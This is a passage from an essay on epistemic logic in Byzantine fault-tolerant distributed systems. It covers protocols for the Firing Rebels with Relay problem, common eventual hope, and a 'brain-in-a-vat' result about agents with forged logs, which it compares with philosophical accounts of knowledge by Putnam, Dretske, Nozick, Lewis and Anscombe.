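Passing the test is enough for belief. Suppose agent 3 reports to agent 1 that agent 2 reported φ. Agent 1 then believes *H*<sub>3</sub>*H*<sub>2</sub>φ. If agent 1 has *f* + 1 separate chains like this, at least one has only correct agents, because each faulty agent can spoil at most one chain. Suppose it is the chain through agents 3 and 2. A correct agent's hopes are true. Since agent 3 is correct, *H*<sub>2</sub>φ is true, and since agent 2 is also correct, φ is true. This reasoning holds at every look-alike point where agent 1 is correct, so agent 1 believes φ.

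A message may pass through the same agent twice, but the paper proves that removing the loop still leaves a valid chain, so there are only finitely many chains to check. An agent looking for a multipede directly would have to compare all the runs it cannot rule out.

The test can miss beliefs that an agent has. In the investigators example, all reports come from two people, so there are at most two separate chains, but the test requires three when *f* = 2. The decision-maker therefore fails the test even under a protocol that would let it find out the truth.

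To act together, agents often need to know something about each other's beliefs. The paper shows that *k* + *f* separate chains reporting an event are enough for an agent to believe that at least *k* agents that will never fail believe it occurred. For *k* = *f* + 1, 2*f* + 1 chains are enough.

### Firing Rebels with Relay

The same number appears in a problem called Firing Rebels with Relay, which Fruzsa, Kuznets and Schmid (2021), in *Fire!*, analyse using belief and hope. Each agent may observe an event START and may perform an action FIRE. At the plant, START could be a gas alarm at an agent's own detector, and FIRE could be the shutdown of its machinery. The agents must meet three requirements:

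- **Correctness.** If at least 2*f* + 1 agents learn that START occurred at a correct agent, all correct agents eventually fire.
- **Unforgeability.** If a correct agent fires, START occurred at a correct agent.
- **Relay.** If a correct agent fires, all correct agents eventually fire.

"Learn" here means "come to believe". The agents do not have to fire at the same time. The problem is a simplified version of consistent broadcasting, a method Srikanth and Toueg introduced in 1987. Designers have since used it to synchronize clocks and reach agreement in Byzantine systems.

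If agents can only crash, the problem is easy. Any agent that observes START or receives a notification fires and notifies everyone else. With Byzantine faults, this rule would let one faulty agent shut down the whole plant by sending a false notification. Agents that never fire would satisfy unforgeability and relay, but not correctness.

In some authors' version of correctness, agents must fire if *f* + 1 agents that will never fail have observed START. Fruzsa and colleagues object that whether an agent will ever fail depends on the future, so even complete information about the present would not identify these agents. They therefore require 2*f* + 1 agents of any kind to have observed START. At most *f* of these can ever fail, which leaves at least *f* + 1, enough to convince everyone else.

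### A protocol for four agents

The following protocol works the same way as consistent broadcasting. The plant has *n* = 4 agents, with *f* = 1, and every message eventually arrives.

1. An agent sends LEAK to everyone, including itself, once it believes that START occurred at a correct agent. It may believe this because its own alarm went off, or because it received LEAK from two different agents.
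2. An agent fires once it has received LEAK from three different agents.

**Unforgeability holds.** If a correct agent fires, it has received LEAK from three agents, at least two of which never fail. The agents that never fail believed that START had occurred at a correct agent, and a correct agent's beliefs are true, so START had occurred at a correct agent.

**Relay holds.** Two of the agents that sent LEAK to everyone never fail, so every agent eventually receives it from both. Every agent that is still correct then sends LEAK too. At least three agents never fail, so everyone eventually receives LEAK from three agents, and all correct agents fire.

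**Correctness holds.** If three agents learn of START, at least two of them never fail, and these send LEAK to everyone. The rest of the argument is the same as for relay.

An agent that imagines three LEAKs may shut down its machinery on its own. This violates none of the requirements, because the agent is faulty.

### Why one level of hope is not enough

Fruzsa and colleagues ask what an agent must believe before it fires under any correct protocol. Unforgeability requires the agent to believe "start", the statement that START occurred at a correct agent. Relay requires it to believe also that all other correct agents will fire, which they cannot do without believing start themselves. The agent must therefore believe that every agent will eventually hope start, a condition called eventual mutual hope and written *E*<sup>◇H</sup>start. The condition uses hope rather than belief because nobody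 can predict what a faulty agent will come to believe.

These two beliefs are necessary, but agents that fire as soon as they have them may violate relay. Fruzsa and colleagues show this with an example of three agents and *f* = 1, where correct agents send notifications only about what they have observed themselves. Agents 1 and 2 are correct and observe START, while agent 3 is faulty.

| Agent | Did it observe START? | Notifications it receives |
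|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | from agents 2 and 3 |
| 2 | yes | from agent 1 |
| 3 (faulty) | no | from agents 1 and 2 |

Agent 3 falsely notifies agent 1 but sends nothing to agent 2. Agent 1 reasons that each of the others either has observed START or is faulty, and a faulty agent hopes for everything. Agent 1 therefore believes that everyone will hope for start, and it fires.

Agent 2 cannot draw this conclusion about agent 3. Agent 1 might be faulty and have sent nothing to agent 3. In that case agent 3 would be correct but would have only agent 2's notification, which is not enough to convince it. Agent 2 therefore never fires, although agent 1 has fired.

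### Common eventual hope

Agent 1 was right about what the others would hope, but agent 2 never came to believe the same about everyone else. To prevent this, agents need *common eventual hope*, written *C*<sup>◇H</sup>start. It means that everyone will eventually hope start, and will also eventually hope that everyone will eventually hope start, and so on without end. Formally, *C*<sup>◇H</sup>start is the weakest statement χ that satisfies

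χ ↔ *E*<sup>◇H</sup>(start ∧ χ).

Moses proves a similar result for agents that cannot fail and must act simultaneously. Before they act, they need common knowledge of every precondition, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The rebels may fire at different times, so their condition only has to be met eventually. Some of them may also be faulty, so the condition uses hope instead of knowledge.

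Fruzsa and colleagues prove that whenever a correct agent *i* has fired under a protocol that satisfies unforgeability and relay, it believes both start and common eventual hope of start:

fire<sub>i</sub> → *B*<sub>i</sub>(start ∧ *C*<sup>◇H</sup>start).

Here fire<sub>i</sub> means that *i* has fired and is correct. The first belief follows from unforgeability, as before. The proof of the second goes as follows:

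1. Suppose that some correct agent has fired. By relay, every agent will eventually have fired or become faulty.
2. A correct agent that has fired remembers doing so, and therefore believes that a correct agent has fired. A faulty agent hopes for this anyway. So everyone will eventually hope that a correct agent has fired.
3. The same reasoning applies to the situation that everyone will eventually hope for. Repeating it gives common eventual hope that a correct agent has fired.
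4. By unforgeability, if a correct agent has fired, start is true. There is therefore common eventual hope of start.
5. Agent *i* believes that a correct agent has fired, namely itself, so it also believes what follows from this.

Conversely, unforgeability and relay hold if correct agents never fire without this combined belief and always eventually fire once they have it.

The belief in start matters if START is certain to happen. Suppose the plant has a scheduled test in which every alarm will go off. Everyone can predict that all agents will eventually hope start, so common eventual hope exists before any alarm sounds. An agent that fired at this point would violate unforgeability. If START may never happen, agents cannot predict such hopes until it has occurred, so belief in common eventual hope implies belief in start.

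### How infinitely many levels reduce to one

Fruzsa and colleagues show that if *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 and the protocol meets all three requirements, eventual mutual hope of start implies common eventual hope of start. Because of this result, which they call the Lifting Lemma, an agent does not have to check infinitely many levels of hope one by one, which would be impossible.

Suppose that everyone will eventually hope that start holds. At least 2*f* + 1 agents never fail, and for them hope is the same as belief, so these agents eventually learn of START. By correctness, all correct agents eventually fire. Each of them must then believe that everyone will eventually hope that start holds. So everyone eventually hopes this, which adds a second level of hope, and repeating the argument adds every further level.

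The lemma does not apply to the three-agent example, because *f* = 1 requires at least four agents. In the four-agent protocol, it is enough to wait for a third LEAK. At least two of the three LEAKs come from agents that never fail, so those two reach everyone, and two are enough to convince any correct agent. An agent with three LEAKs can therefore believe that everyone will eventually hope start, and the remaining levels follow from the lemma.

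*Network Abstractions for Characterizing Communication Requirements in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (2023) examines which networks allow agents to form the beliefs that these results require for the same problem. It calls a group of agents a *k*-strong root if, for every agent outside the group, at least *k* paths lead from the group to that agent and share only that endpoint. If agents 2 and 4 at the plant detect the leak and each have direct links to agents 1 and 3, they form a 2-strong root, which gives agents 1 and 3 the two separate reports they need when *f* = 1.

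## Which assumptions does the result need?

The proofs of the Brain-in-a-Vat Lemma show that the deception is possible if at least one agent may fail, the deceived agent is gullible, and the others are delayable. They do not show whether each condition is necessary. One way to find out is to drop the conditions one at a time and see what the valve controller can then know.

As before, the controller is agent 1 in the plant with *n* = 3 and, unless stated otherwise, *f* = 1. Its log contains the arrival of OPEN, the opening of the valve and the sending of DONE. Published results settle only some of the cases below. The rest are inferences from the definitions, and a table shows which are which.

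### No faults, or only mild ones

If *f* = 0, no possible run contains a fault. As Fruzsa notes, it is then common knowledge that all agents, actions and events are correct. The controller knows that it opened the valve, and it knows from the single message OPEN that the tank was full.

If agents can fail only by crashing, a fault never writes a log entry. Every entry is therefore accurate at every look-alike point, so the controller knows that it opened the valve. It also knows that the tank was full, because agent 2 sends OPEN only when the tank is full.

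An agent can know what it did and still not know that it is correct, because an asynchronous agent that crashed just after its last log entry has the same log as one that is waiting for its next turn. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* covers only crashes and sending omissions, but it also defines belief relative to the set of nonfaulty agents, because an agent may not know whether it belongs to that set.

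Sending omissions are a borderline case. Suppose the controller issues DONE but its transmitter drops the message. The controller knows that it issued the report, but not whether the report left. The notation of the 2019 framework could express this fault as an imagined sending that can occur only when the protocol requires a real one. This false memory is very limited, since it cannot affect the entries for the valve or OPEN.

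### One agent that cannot fail

Suppose everyone knows that the pump station, agent 3, can never fail. The controller, agent 1, can still be fooled, because in the brain-in-a-vat run agent 3 can be correct and idle while agent 1 imagines receiving messages from it. Agent 1 knows that agent 3 is correct, but does not know that it has ever heard from agent 3.

Agent 3 knows that it is correct, so it knows everything it hopes. When it records DONE, it knows that agent 1 sent the message, but not that the valve opened, because agent 1 may be faulty. If it records OPEN from agent 1, whose protocol never permits it to send that message, it knows that agent 1 is faulty, which no gullible agent can know about another agent.

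But as long as agent 3 may be idle, it cannot pass its knowledge on to agent 1, because agent 1 might have imagined whatever it receives.

### False perceptions without false actions, and the reverse

In the model, false perceptions and faulty actions are separate kinds of fault. A gullible agent can have both, but a designer might be able to exclude one of them.

If false perceptions are the only faults, the agent took every action in its log by following its protocol. The controller then knows that it opened the valve and sent DONE. It does not know that anyone told it to, because its perception of OPEN may be false.

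Now suppose that perceptions are reliable but actions and the records of them are not. The controller knows that agent 2 sent OPEN, but not that the tank was full, because a fault may have caused agent 2 to send the message. The controller also can't tell from its record of opening the valve whether the valve moved. A position sensor would help in this case, because a fault can't produce a false reading. If the sensor read "open", the controller would know that the valve is open, but not that it opened the valve by following its protocol.

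Reliable perceptions also let an agent use the limit on faults. Suppose the controller receives an OPEN from the pump station, whose protocol never permits one. In the standard model, the controller may have imagined the message. If perceptions are reliable, the message must be real, so the pump station (agent 3) is faulty. Since at most one agent can be faulty (*f* = 1), the controller then knows that it is correct and that its whole log is accurate.

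The table shows what agent 1 knows if its log contains only the three original entries.

| Possible faults | OPEN really arrived | The tank was full | Agent 1 opened the valve | Agent 1 is correct | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | known | known | known | known | Fruzsa |
| crashes only | known | known | known | not known | inference |
| false perceptions only | not known | not known | known | not known | inference |
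| faulty or misrecorded actions only | known | not known | not known | not known | inference |
| any, but never at agent 1 | known | not known | known | known | inference |
| any, but never at agent 3 | not known | not known | not known | not known | published lemma |
| any | not known | not known | not known | not known | published lemma |

### When the other agents cannot be idle

Every version of the proof freezes the other agents, so nobody sends a real message while the deceived agent's log fills up. This is a substantial assumption in lock-step systems, which Schlögl and colleagues describe informally as systems where every correct agent sends a message to every agent in each round. But their formal model lets the environment postpone the first synced round for an arbitrarily long time.

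Suppose instead that every round is synced and that every correct agent must broadcast in each one. The other agents are no longer delayable, so the lemma does not apply. Suppose also, as the lock-step model already does, that every real message enters its recipient's log in the round it is sent, even if the recipient is faulty. A faulty agent can ignore such messages, but its knowledge depends on its log, so a single unwanted entry can make a forgery fail.

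To test this on the plant, suppose that in every round agents 2 and 3 each broadcast REPORT if they have received DONE and NO REPORT if they have not. A fault has written two false entries in agent 1's log, which record that it opened the valve and broadcast DONE in round 2½.

1. Agents 2 and 3 are correct, because agent 1 is the one permitted faulty agent. Neither has received DONE.
2. In round 3½, both broadcast NO REPORT.
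3. Both messages enter agent 1's log. A fault could add false entries beside them, but no fault in the model can keep them out.
4. If agent 1 were correct, DONE would have reached both of the others, and both would now be sending false replies. Only one agent can be faulty, so agent 1 knows that it is faulty.

The replies therefore expose the deception, but a single reply would not be enough. If only agent 3 answered, agent 1 could conclude only that either agent 3 or agent 1 itself was faulty. Since an agent's beliefs rest on the assumption that it is correct, the deceived controller would falsely believe the pump station had failed.

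In larger systems, agent 1 needs *f* + 1 contradicting replies. If agent 1 is faulty, at least *n* − *f* of the others are correct, so agent 1 is certain to get enough replies when *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1.

Replies can also confirm a true record. Suppose that agent 1 really sent DONE and that its log for round 3½ contains REPORT from agent 3 and no NO REPORT. Agent 1 can match log entries to rounds, because in this system each round adds exactly one entry. Now take any look-alike point:

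- **Agent 1 is correct there.** It then sent DONE by following its protocol.
- **Agent 1 is faulty there.** Agent 3 is then correct, and its real reply is in the log. The only reply from agent 3 is REPORT, so agent 3 really received DONE, and agent 1 must have sent it.

Agent 1 therefore knows that it sent DONE, though a fault may have caused it to do so. It also knows that the reply correctly occurred. The published theorems rule out such knowledge for every event in the systems they cover, so they do not extend to this system.

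The agent still does not know that it opened the valve. A fault could have made it imagine opening the valve but actually send DONE in the same round, and agent 3 would have replied the same way. To settle this, agent 3 would need to observe the valve, for example with a flow meter, and report the reading in every round.

Compulsory rounds are not enough without such replies. If agents 2 and 3 never tell agent 1 what they have received, agent 1 can imagine the opening and the report while everyone else works normally, and its log will be the same as if both were real. Agent 1 can also be fooled if a fault can block or overwrite a real message in its log, as van der Meyden's scheme allows, because it could then imagine two REPORTs in place of the two real messages. If *f* = 2, agent 3 could also be faulty and send a false REPORT, so agent 1 would need that reply from both other agents.

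Digital signatures might work without compulsory rounds. Suppose agent 3 signs each receipt with a key that only it has, and the receipt quotes a number unique to the report. If no fault can put a valid signature into agent 1's log, agent 1 cannot imagine a signed receipt, so it is no longer fully gullible. With *f* = 1, agent 1 can conclude from such a receipt that it really sent DONE, by the same two cases as before. Signing its own log would not help agent 1, because an intruder in its memory could presumably use its key too.

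The proofs by Fruzsa and by Schlögl and colleagues cover only systems in which the other agents can be idle. They leave open exactly how much compulsory activity and feedback an agent needs before it can know something about its past.

### Does it matter how unlikely the deception is?

The definition of knowledge does not depend on how likely a run is, but designers already exclude some runs because they are unlikely. A designer who sets *f* = 1 for a plant with four controllers excludes possible runs in which two of them fail. If each controller independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance that a given pair both fail is one in a million. An accidental fault that writes a long, consistent and entirely false log is presumably much rarer, so it seems arbitrary to exclude the double failure but not the false log.

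I would not extend this criticism to sabotage, where an intruder can choose the very log that chance would almost never produce. 

Designers use the Byzantine model largely to get guarantees against such an opponent, so it makes sense to count every run the opponent could cause. For a plant that faces only breakdowns, a designer could reasonably exclude runs with perfect forgeries, and the controller would then know much more.

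### What a probabilistic version would say

A less drastic option is to keep the forged runs and ask how confident the controller should be. This requires probabilities, which the model lacks because the adversary's choices are arbitrary. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (2020) illustrates the problem with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice's flag determines whether she fires. If the flag is set by chance, Bob can work out how likely she is to be firing when he receives no message, but this probability is undefined if the flag is set by an arbitrary choice.

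According to the paper, Halpern and Tuttle deal with this by fixing the arbitrary choices first. They treat each way of fixing them as an adversary and calculate probabilities separately for each one. At the plant, the controller's record is certain to be true if the adversary never interferes, and certain to be false if the adversary always forges it. To get a single probability, one also has to specify how likely each adversary is.

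Suppose the controller's memory is corrupted on a given day with probability *c*. A working controller ends the day with the log in question with probability *a*, and a corrupted one does so with probability *b*. For simplicity, assume that a corrupted controller never opened the valve. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the recorded opening took place is

(1 − *c*)*a* / ((1 − *c*)*a* + *cb*).

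The figures in the table are invented for illustration.

| Situation | *c* | *a* | *b* | Confidence that the valve opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental corruption, common log | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 99.9999998% |
| Intruder who always writes this log, common log | 0.001 | 0.5 | 1 | 99.8% |
| Intruder who always writes this log, rare log | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 1 | 9.1% |

Confidence stays below 100 percent in every row, in line with the theorem, but the theorem does not distinguish between the first row and the last. The last row also shows that the log can be untrustworthy even when corruption is rare. If the tank fills on one day in ten thousand and an intruder forges the log on one day in a thousand, most logs that record an opening are forged.

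How much confirmations help also depends on the kind of fault. If an accidental fault has a one-in-a-hundred chance of producing each additional matching entry, each confirmation divides *b* by a hundred. An intruder can write the confirmations too, so *b* stays at 1 and they add no evidence.

*An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) combines knowledge and probability to analyze a related problem, but does not directly provide this kind of confidence. In this problem, processes must agree on a decision although any message may be lost, and no deterministic algorithm can guarantee agreement. Varghese and Lynch had earlier used a random number in an algorithm that reduces the chance of disagreement to 1/*R* after *R* rounds, and proved that no algorithm could get below 1/(*R* + 1). Lehnherr and Rajsbaum close the gap between these two figures.

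Their method also fixes the adversary's choices first (which inputs to give and which messages to lose) and then calculates probabilities over the processes' coin tosses. But the processes never fail, and the probabilities represent the adversary's uncertainty rather than a process's. To apply the method to false memories, one would have to add runs with corrupted logs and give each agent its own probabilities over the runs it cannot tell apart.

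### Machine-checked proofs

*Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* checks related results about distributed systems using MCK, a program that takes a finite model of a protocol and determines whether a given statement about knowledge holds in it. The checks showed that agents in several published protocols could decide earlier using the information they already exchange.

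MCK uses the same definition of knowledge as the theorems about false memories, but the paper applies MCK only to small models with crashes and sending omissions. Byzantine faults make checking harder because, if agents forward everything they have recorded, their records grow exponentially, whereas in optimized versions for milder faults they grow quadratically. The three-round plant is probably small enough for MCK to check, but the result would hold only for that plant.

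A proof for all systems would require a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a general argument. *TPTL-DIST* (Enríquez Mendoza, Speight and Rahli, 2026) uses one called Agda to formalize a logic for distributed systems with real-time deadlines. The paper uses this formalization to give a machine-checked proof of the timeliness of Pistis, a broadcast protocol that tolerates Byzantine agents.

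Their logic can state that an agent is correct, or that it sent or received a message. But it records all such facts in one global list, with no separate log for each agent, and it has no operator for what holds in every situation that looks the same to an agent. It would need both to express the Brain-in-a-Vat Lemma.

Fruzsa and Schlögl and colleagues prove their versions of the lemma by hand. Their proofs consist mostly of induction over rounds and case checks, so they are well suited to a proof assistant. A formal version of the lock-step lemma would also have to correct the lemma's claim about how the modified run may continue.

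## Is this the philosophers' brain in a vat?

Philosophers use the brain in a vat to ask whether anyone can know anything about the world. In the standard story, a computer stimulates a bodiless brain so that its experiences match those of an ordinary life. Hilary Putnam told the story in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) to argue that we are not such brains. Fruzsa borrows the name for her lemma but mentions the philosophical debate only in a footnote, so it is not obvious how much the two scenarios have in common.

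Kraft (2020) points out in *Brains in a Vat and Memory* that the story has many versions. The table compares the formal scenario with three versions he discusses.

| | Lifelong vat | Recent vat | Recent vat with altered memories | Brain-in-a-vat run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the victim? | a brain that never had a body | someone kidnapped last year | an alien kidnapped last year | one agent, such as the valve controller |
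| When does the deception start? | at the start of its life | last year | last year, but it also covers earlier memories | in the first round |
| What is the victim wrong about? | its surroundings | its present surroundings | its surroundings and its past | everything in its log, including its own actions |
| What can it still rely on? | its reasoning | its reasoning and its older memories | its reasoning and its concepts | its reasoning, its protocol and its initial state |
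| What else exists? | only the computer | the ordinary world | the aliens' world | the plant and the other agents |

The formal scenario goes further than the usual story, in which only perception is faked. A brain in a vat may wrongly believe it raised its arm, but only because it has false sensations of the arm going up. In the formal scenario, an imagined action is a separate kind of fault, so the controller can have a false record of opening the valve without any false perception.

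The deceived agent in the formal model also keeps more knowledge of the world than a brain that has always been in a vat, because it can still rely on its initial state, which faults cannot change. Suppose the controller and the pump station start with the same plant number in every possible run. The controller then knows which number the pump station started with, even in a brain-in-a-vat run.

### Why a lifelong brain could not say that it was one

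Putnam's argument depends on the claim that a word can refer to a kind of thing only if the speaker has had some causal contact with things of that kind, or with things that can be used to describe them. Šuster (2016), in *Dreams in a Vat*, recalls Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The trail does not depict Churchill, because the ant has no connection with him.

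In Kraft's reconstruction, the argument runs as follows:

1. In my language, "hand" refers to hands.
2. A lifelong brain in a vat has never had causal contact with hands, so in its language "hand" does not refer to hands.
3. Therefore I am not a lifelong brain in a vat.

The same reasoning applies to "brain" and "vat". When a brain that has always been in a vat thinks "I am a brain in a vat", its words refer at most to something like the parts of the computer program that cause its experiences. The brain is not made of program parts, so its thought is false. Therefore, anyone who can wonder whether they are an actual brain in an actual vat is not one.

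According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism*, some critics of the first step object that people who do not know whether they are brains in vats do not know what their words refer to either. David Christensen replied that speakers can take this step in whatever language they speak, without knowing which language it is.

Šuster raises a different problem. Putnam wrote that the brain's sentence is false "if it says anything", but perhaps it means nothing, like the ant's trail. Then neither the sentence nor its negation would be true or false, and any version of the argument that infers the truth of the negation from "my sentence 'I am a brain in a vat' is not true" would fail.

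Thomas Nagel doubted that the argument would be much comfort even if it worked. A sceptic who accepted it could still say, "Perhaps I cannot even think the truth of what I am."

### Recent vats and altered memories

The most common reply accepts Putnam's argument for brains that have always been in vats, but considers someone who lived an ordinary life until last year, when they were kidnapped and their brain was put in a vat. This person has had plenty of contact with hands, brains and vats, so their words still refer to these things, and they can correctly think that they are in a vat.

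Kraft considers this a weak reply, because the victim has too much evidence against the story. Last year's technology could not keep a brain alive in a vat, the operation would have cost a fortune, and nobody had a motive. The story is still possible, but the victim can reasonably dismiss it. Even if it were true, it would not cast doubt on the victim's beliefs about earlier years.

He therefore adds false memories. On a distant planet, aliens hold a lottery to control their population and put the losers in vats. They think it would be cruel to let the losers know, so they first alter all of the losers' factual memories, while leaving their concepts and reasoning alone. The victims cannot use their beliefs about technology, costs and motives as evidence, because these are now false too. But the victims still have their old causal connections, so Putnam's argument does not apply.

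This is the philosophical version closest to the formal one. In both, the victim's memory works properly but contains false information. Kraft's aliens alter memories that were once accurate, whereas the controller's false entries are false from the start because faults produce them. The controller cannot use the kind of evidence Kraft lists either. A fault might have produced any report in its log that forgeries were too expensive. Such a fact would help only if it held in every possible run, and then the modeller would already have excluded the forgeries.

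Kraft rules out deception in which a robot receives all of its "beliefs" by WiFi, including beliefs about its reasons for them. Such a victim could not trust its own reasoning, and anyone who suspected they were in its position could not trust the sceptical argument behind the suspicion. Faults write every entry in the controller's log, but not its conclusions. The model credits the controller with every conclusion that follows from the entries. The controller therefore seems to meet Kraft's condition, though only because the modeller does the reasoning for it.

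### Does Putnam's argument apply to the controller?

In the formal model, the modeller's rule π fixes what statements mean, whatever the agents have experienced. "The valve correctly opened" is true or false even at points where the controller has never had contact with a valve. The ignorance theorem requires only a look-alike point where the statement is false. The controller doesn't have to think or say anything there, so Putnam's claim about reference does not affect the theorem.

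The other two objections have no counterpart in the model either. Every statement is true or false at every point, so Šuster's gap cannot arise. The knowledge operator applies to every statement the modeller can express, even one about the message identifiers, which no agent sees. There is therefore no truth that the controller is unable to consider in Nagel's sense, although there are many it cannot know.

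Putnam's argument could still count against calling the controller's belief false, because doing so assumes that the log entry is about a valve. If an entry means whatever usually causes it, then for a controller that has only ever imagined opening a valve, "open valve" might mean a certain memory fault, and the entry would be true.

But the engineers built this controller to operate a real valve, which also exists in the brain-in-a-vat run. Kraft notes that people can inherit reference from others, which is how we can talk about mammoths. The controller can presumably inherit reference from its designers, so on this point it resembles a brain recently put in a vat, although it is deceived from the first round.

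### Knowledge and its consequences

The result depends much more on the definition of knowledge than on any theory of meaning. The definition makes two choices that many philosophers reject. It counts every look-alike point, however far-fetched, and it makes knowledge closed under known implication. Closure means that an agent that knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, also knows ψ:

*K*<sub>i</sub>φ ∧ *K*<sub>i</sub>(φ → ψ) → *K*<sub>i</sub>ψ.

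This follows from the definition, because if φ and φ → ψ are both true at every look-alike point, so is ψ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure* also gives a simpler version, found mainly in epistemic logic, which requires only that φ implies ψ, whether or not the agent knows this. In an interpreted system the two versions coincide for implications that hold at every point, because every agent knows those.

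Sceptics often argue from closure. Applied to the controller, the argument is:

1. If the controller knows that it correctly opened the valve, it knows that it is not a brain in a vat, because the first statement implies the second.
2. It does not know that it is not a brain in a vat.
3. Therefore it does not know that it correctly opened the valve.

The published proof does not depend on this argument. But anyone who accepts the second step and still thinks the controller knows about the valve has to reject the first step, which means rejecting closure. Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick both rejected closure.

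### How Dretske and Nozick would resist

Dretske's best-known example is a visitor to a zoo who sees a zebra. The visitor knows that the animal is a zebra, but arguably does not know that it is not a mule painted to look like one. *Tell Me Something I Don’t Know* explains that Dretske held that knowing something requires a "conclusive reason" to believe it, which is roughly a reason one would not have if the belief were false. If the animal were not a zebra, it would probably be a giraffe or a lion and would look different, whereas a painted mule would look the same.

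Nozick's condition is similar but concerns the belief itself. A person knows φ only if φ is true, they believe φ, they would not believe φ if it were false, and they would still believe φ in slightly different circumstances where it remained true.

To apply this to the plant, one has to add a measure of how close two runs are, which the formal model lacks. Suppose three runs are possible: the working run, the brain-in-a-vat run with the same log, and a quiet day when the tank does not fill and the log stays empty. Suppose also that the quiet day is closer to the working run than the brain-in-a-vat run is. Using the definition of belief as what follows if one is correct, Nozick's test gives these results in the working run:

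| Statement | Closest run where it is false | Does the controller believe it there? | Does the controller know it, according to Nozick? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I correctly opened the valve." | quiet day | no | yes |
| "I am not a brain in a vat." | brain-in-a-vat run | yes | no |
| "I correctly opened the valve and I am not a brain in a vat." | quiet day | no | yes |

The first two rows are the result Nozick wanted. The third is awkward because the controller knows a conjunction but does not know one of its conjuncts.

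Cases like this make it hard to limit the failure of closure to sceptical arguments. In *Epistemic Closure and Epistemic Logic I*, Holliday calls this the problem of containment and studies it using formal models of several such theories. He describes Saul Kripke's "barrage" of arguments that closure fails almost everywhere on Nozick's account.

Nozick's test also supports part of the theorem. The closest run in which the controller is faulty is presumably one with a single fault that leaves no entry, such as fail(1). The controller would still believe that it was correct, so by Nozick's standard it does not know that it is correct. He would disagree with the theorem only about events and actions.

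His answer about the valve depends on the surroundings. If an intruder were in the plant and had nearly forged today's log, the brain-in-a-vat run might be closer than the quiet day. The controller would then not know that it had opened the valve, even if it had done so and its log was the same. An agent therefore cannot always tell whether it has this kind of knowledge, so a protocol cannot make the agent's actions depend on whether it does.

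### Relevant alternatives and belief

On Dretske's account and related theories, knowing φ requires ruling out only the relevant alternatives to φ. These theories can keep closure. Dretske thought that they lead to its failure "naturally" but "not inevitably", according to an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on closure. Closure fails if each statement has its own relevant alternatives, because the brain-in-a-vat run can then be irrelevant to "I correctly opened the valve" but relevant to "I am not a brain in a vat". If the same alternatives are relevant to every statement, closure holds for the same reason as in the formal definition.

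David Lewis took the second approach but let the set of alternatives change with the conversation. Engineers discussing yesterday's shift can truly say that the controller knows it opened the valve. Once someone mentions forged logs, forgeries become relevant and the same sentence is false. This is a form of contextualism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextualism in Epistemology* describes as the view that the standards for knowledge are low in most contexts but can rise so high that few or no beliefs meet them.

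The definition of belief as knowledge conditional on correctness seems to belong to this family of theories. It excludes every look-alike point where the agent is faulty, whatever statement is being evaluated. The table compares the four accounts for a controller in the working run.

| Attitude | Which alternatives count? | "I correctly opened the valve" | "I am not a brain in a vat" | Does closure hold? | Can the attitude be false? |
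|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal knowledge | every look-alike point | no | no | yes | no |
| Knowledge for Dretske or Nozick | those relevant or close enough for the statement | yes | no | no | no |
| Knowledge for Lewis | those relevant in the conversation | yes, until someone raises the possibility of forgery | yes, until someone raises the possibility of forgery | yes, within one conversation | no |
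| Formal belief | look-alike points where the agent is correct | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The last column shows the main difference between belief and restricted knowledge. On all these philosophical accounts, what actually happened is always relevant, so a deceived controller knows nothing false. Formal belief excludes what actually happened whenever the agent is faulty, so the deceived controller falsely believes that it opened the valve.

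The two also rule out different possibilities. The definition of belief excludes even the most likely faults in the agent itself, but includes even the most unlikely faults in others, up to the limit *f*. In a plant where valves often jam but the monitors have never failed, a relevant-alternatives theorist would probably do the reverse and say that the controller can know from a single OPEN that the tank was full, but can't know from its log alone that the valve had moved.

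Belief has a clear advantage for designing protocols, because an agent always knows whether it believes something. Restricted knowledge is closer to what people usually mean when they say a controller knows it opened the valve.

### Knowing what one is doing

Most of this debate is about knowledge of the outside world, but the formal result also covers an agent's own actions. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without observation. Someone pumping water into a house does not have to watch their arms to know that they are pumping. On her view, if they sincerely say they were not aware of doing something, they were not doing it intentionally.

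Anscombe explains the difference with a shopping list. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the detective's list does not match the contents of the basket, the mistake is in the list, but if the shopper's own list does not match, the mistake is in what he did. Anscombe compares people's knowledge of their intentional actions to the shopper's list, because that knowledge guides what they do.

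The controller's log is like the detective's list, and its protocol is like the shopper's. The theorem concerns only what the agent can conclude from the log, which records its own actions as the same kind of entry as the messages it receives. The model therefore assumes that agents learn of their actions by reading a record, much as an observer would. The theorem does not show that Anscombe was wrong, because the model does not represent the knowledge she describes. An action takes up a single round, and the agent has no local history for the middle of the round, when the action is under way.

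The controller comes closest to such knowledge just before it acts. Once it has recorded OPEN, it knows that it will open the valve if it receives go in the next round. This knowledge comes from its protocol, not from a record of the opening. But it does not know whether it will receive go, so it cannot conclude that it is opening the valve.

One could add an intention to the model, for instance as an extra entry in the controller's local history. The controller would then know that it intended to open the valve, but a brain-in-a-vat run would contain the same entry, so the controller still would not know that it had opened the valve. Crediting it with Anscombe's kind of knowledge would require a different definition of knowledge. Even then, the theorem might apply to past actions, since people know what they did last week by remembering it.

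Donald Davidson doubted that people always know what they are doing intentionally. In his essay "Agency" (1971), a man presses hard as he writes because he wants to make ten carbon copies. He knows only that he is trying, and he may be intentionally making all ten without knowing it.

Like Davidson's man, a working controller does something without knowing that it did, since it opens the valve by following its protocol. But the man is unsure only about the result of his writing. A controller in an asynchronous system without faults is a closer match, because it knows that it sent DONE but not whether the message has arrived. Under Byzantine faults, the controller no longer knows even that it sent anything, whereas Davidson's man still knows that he is writing.

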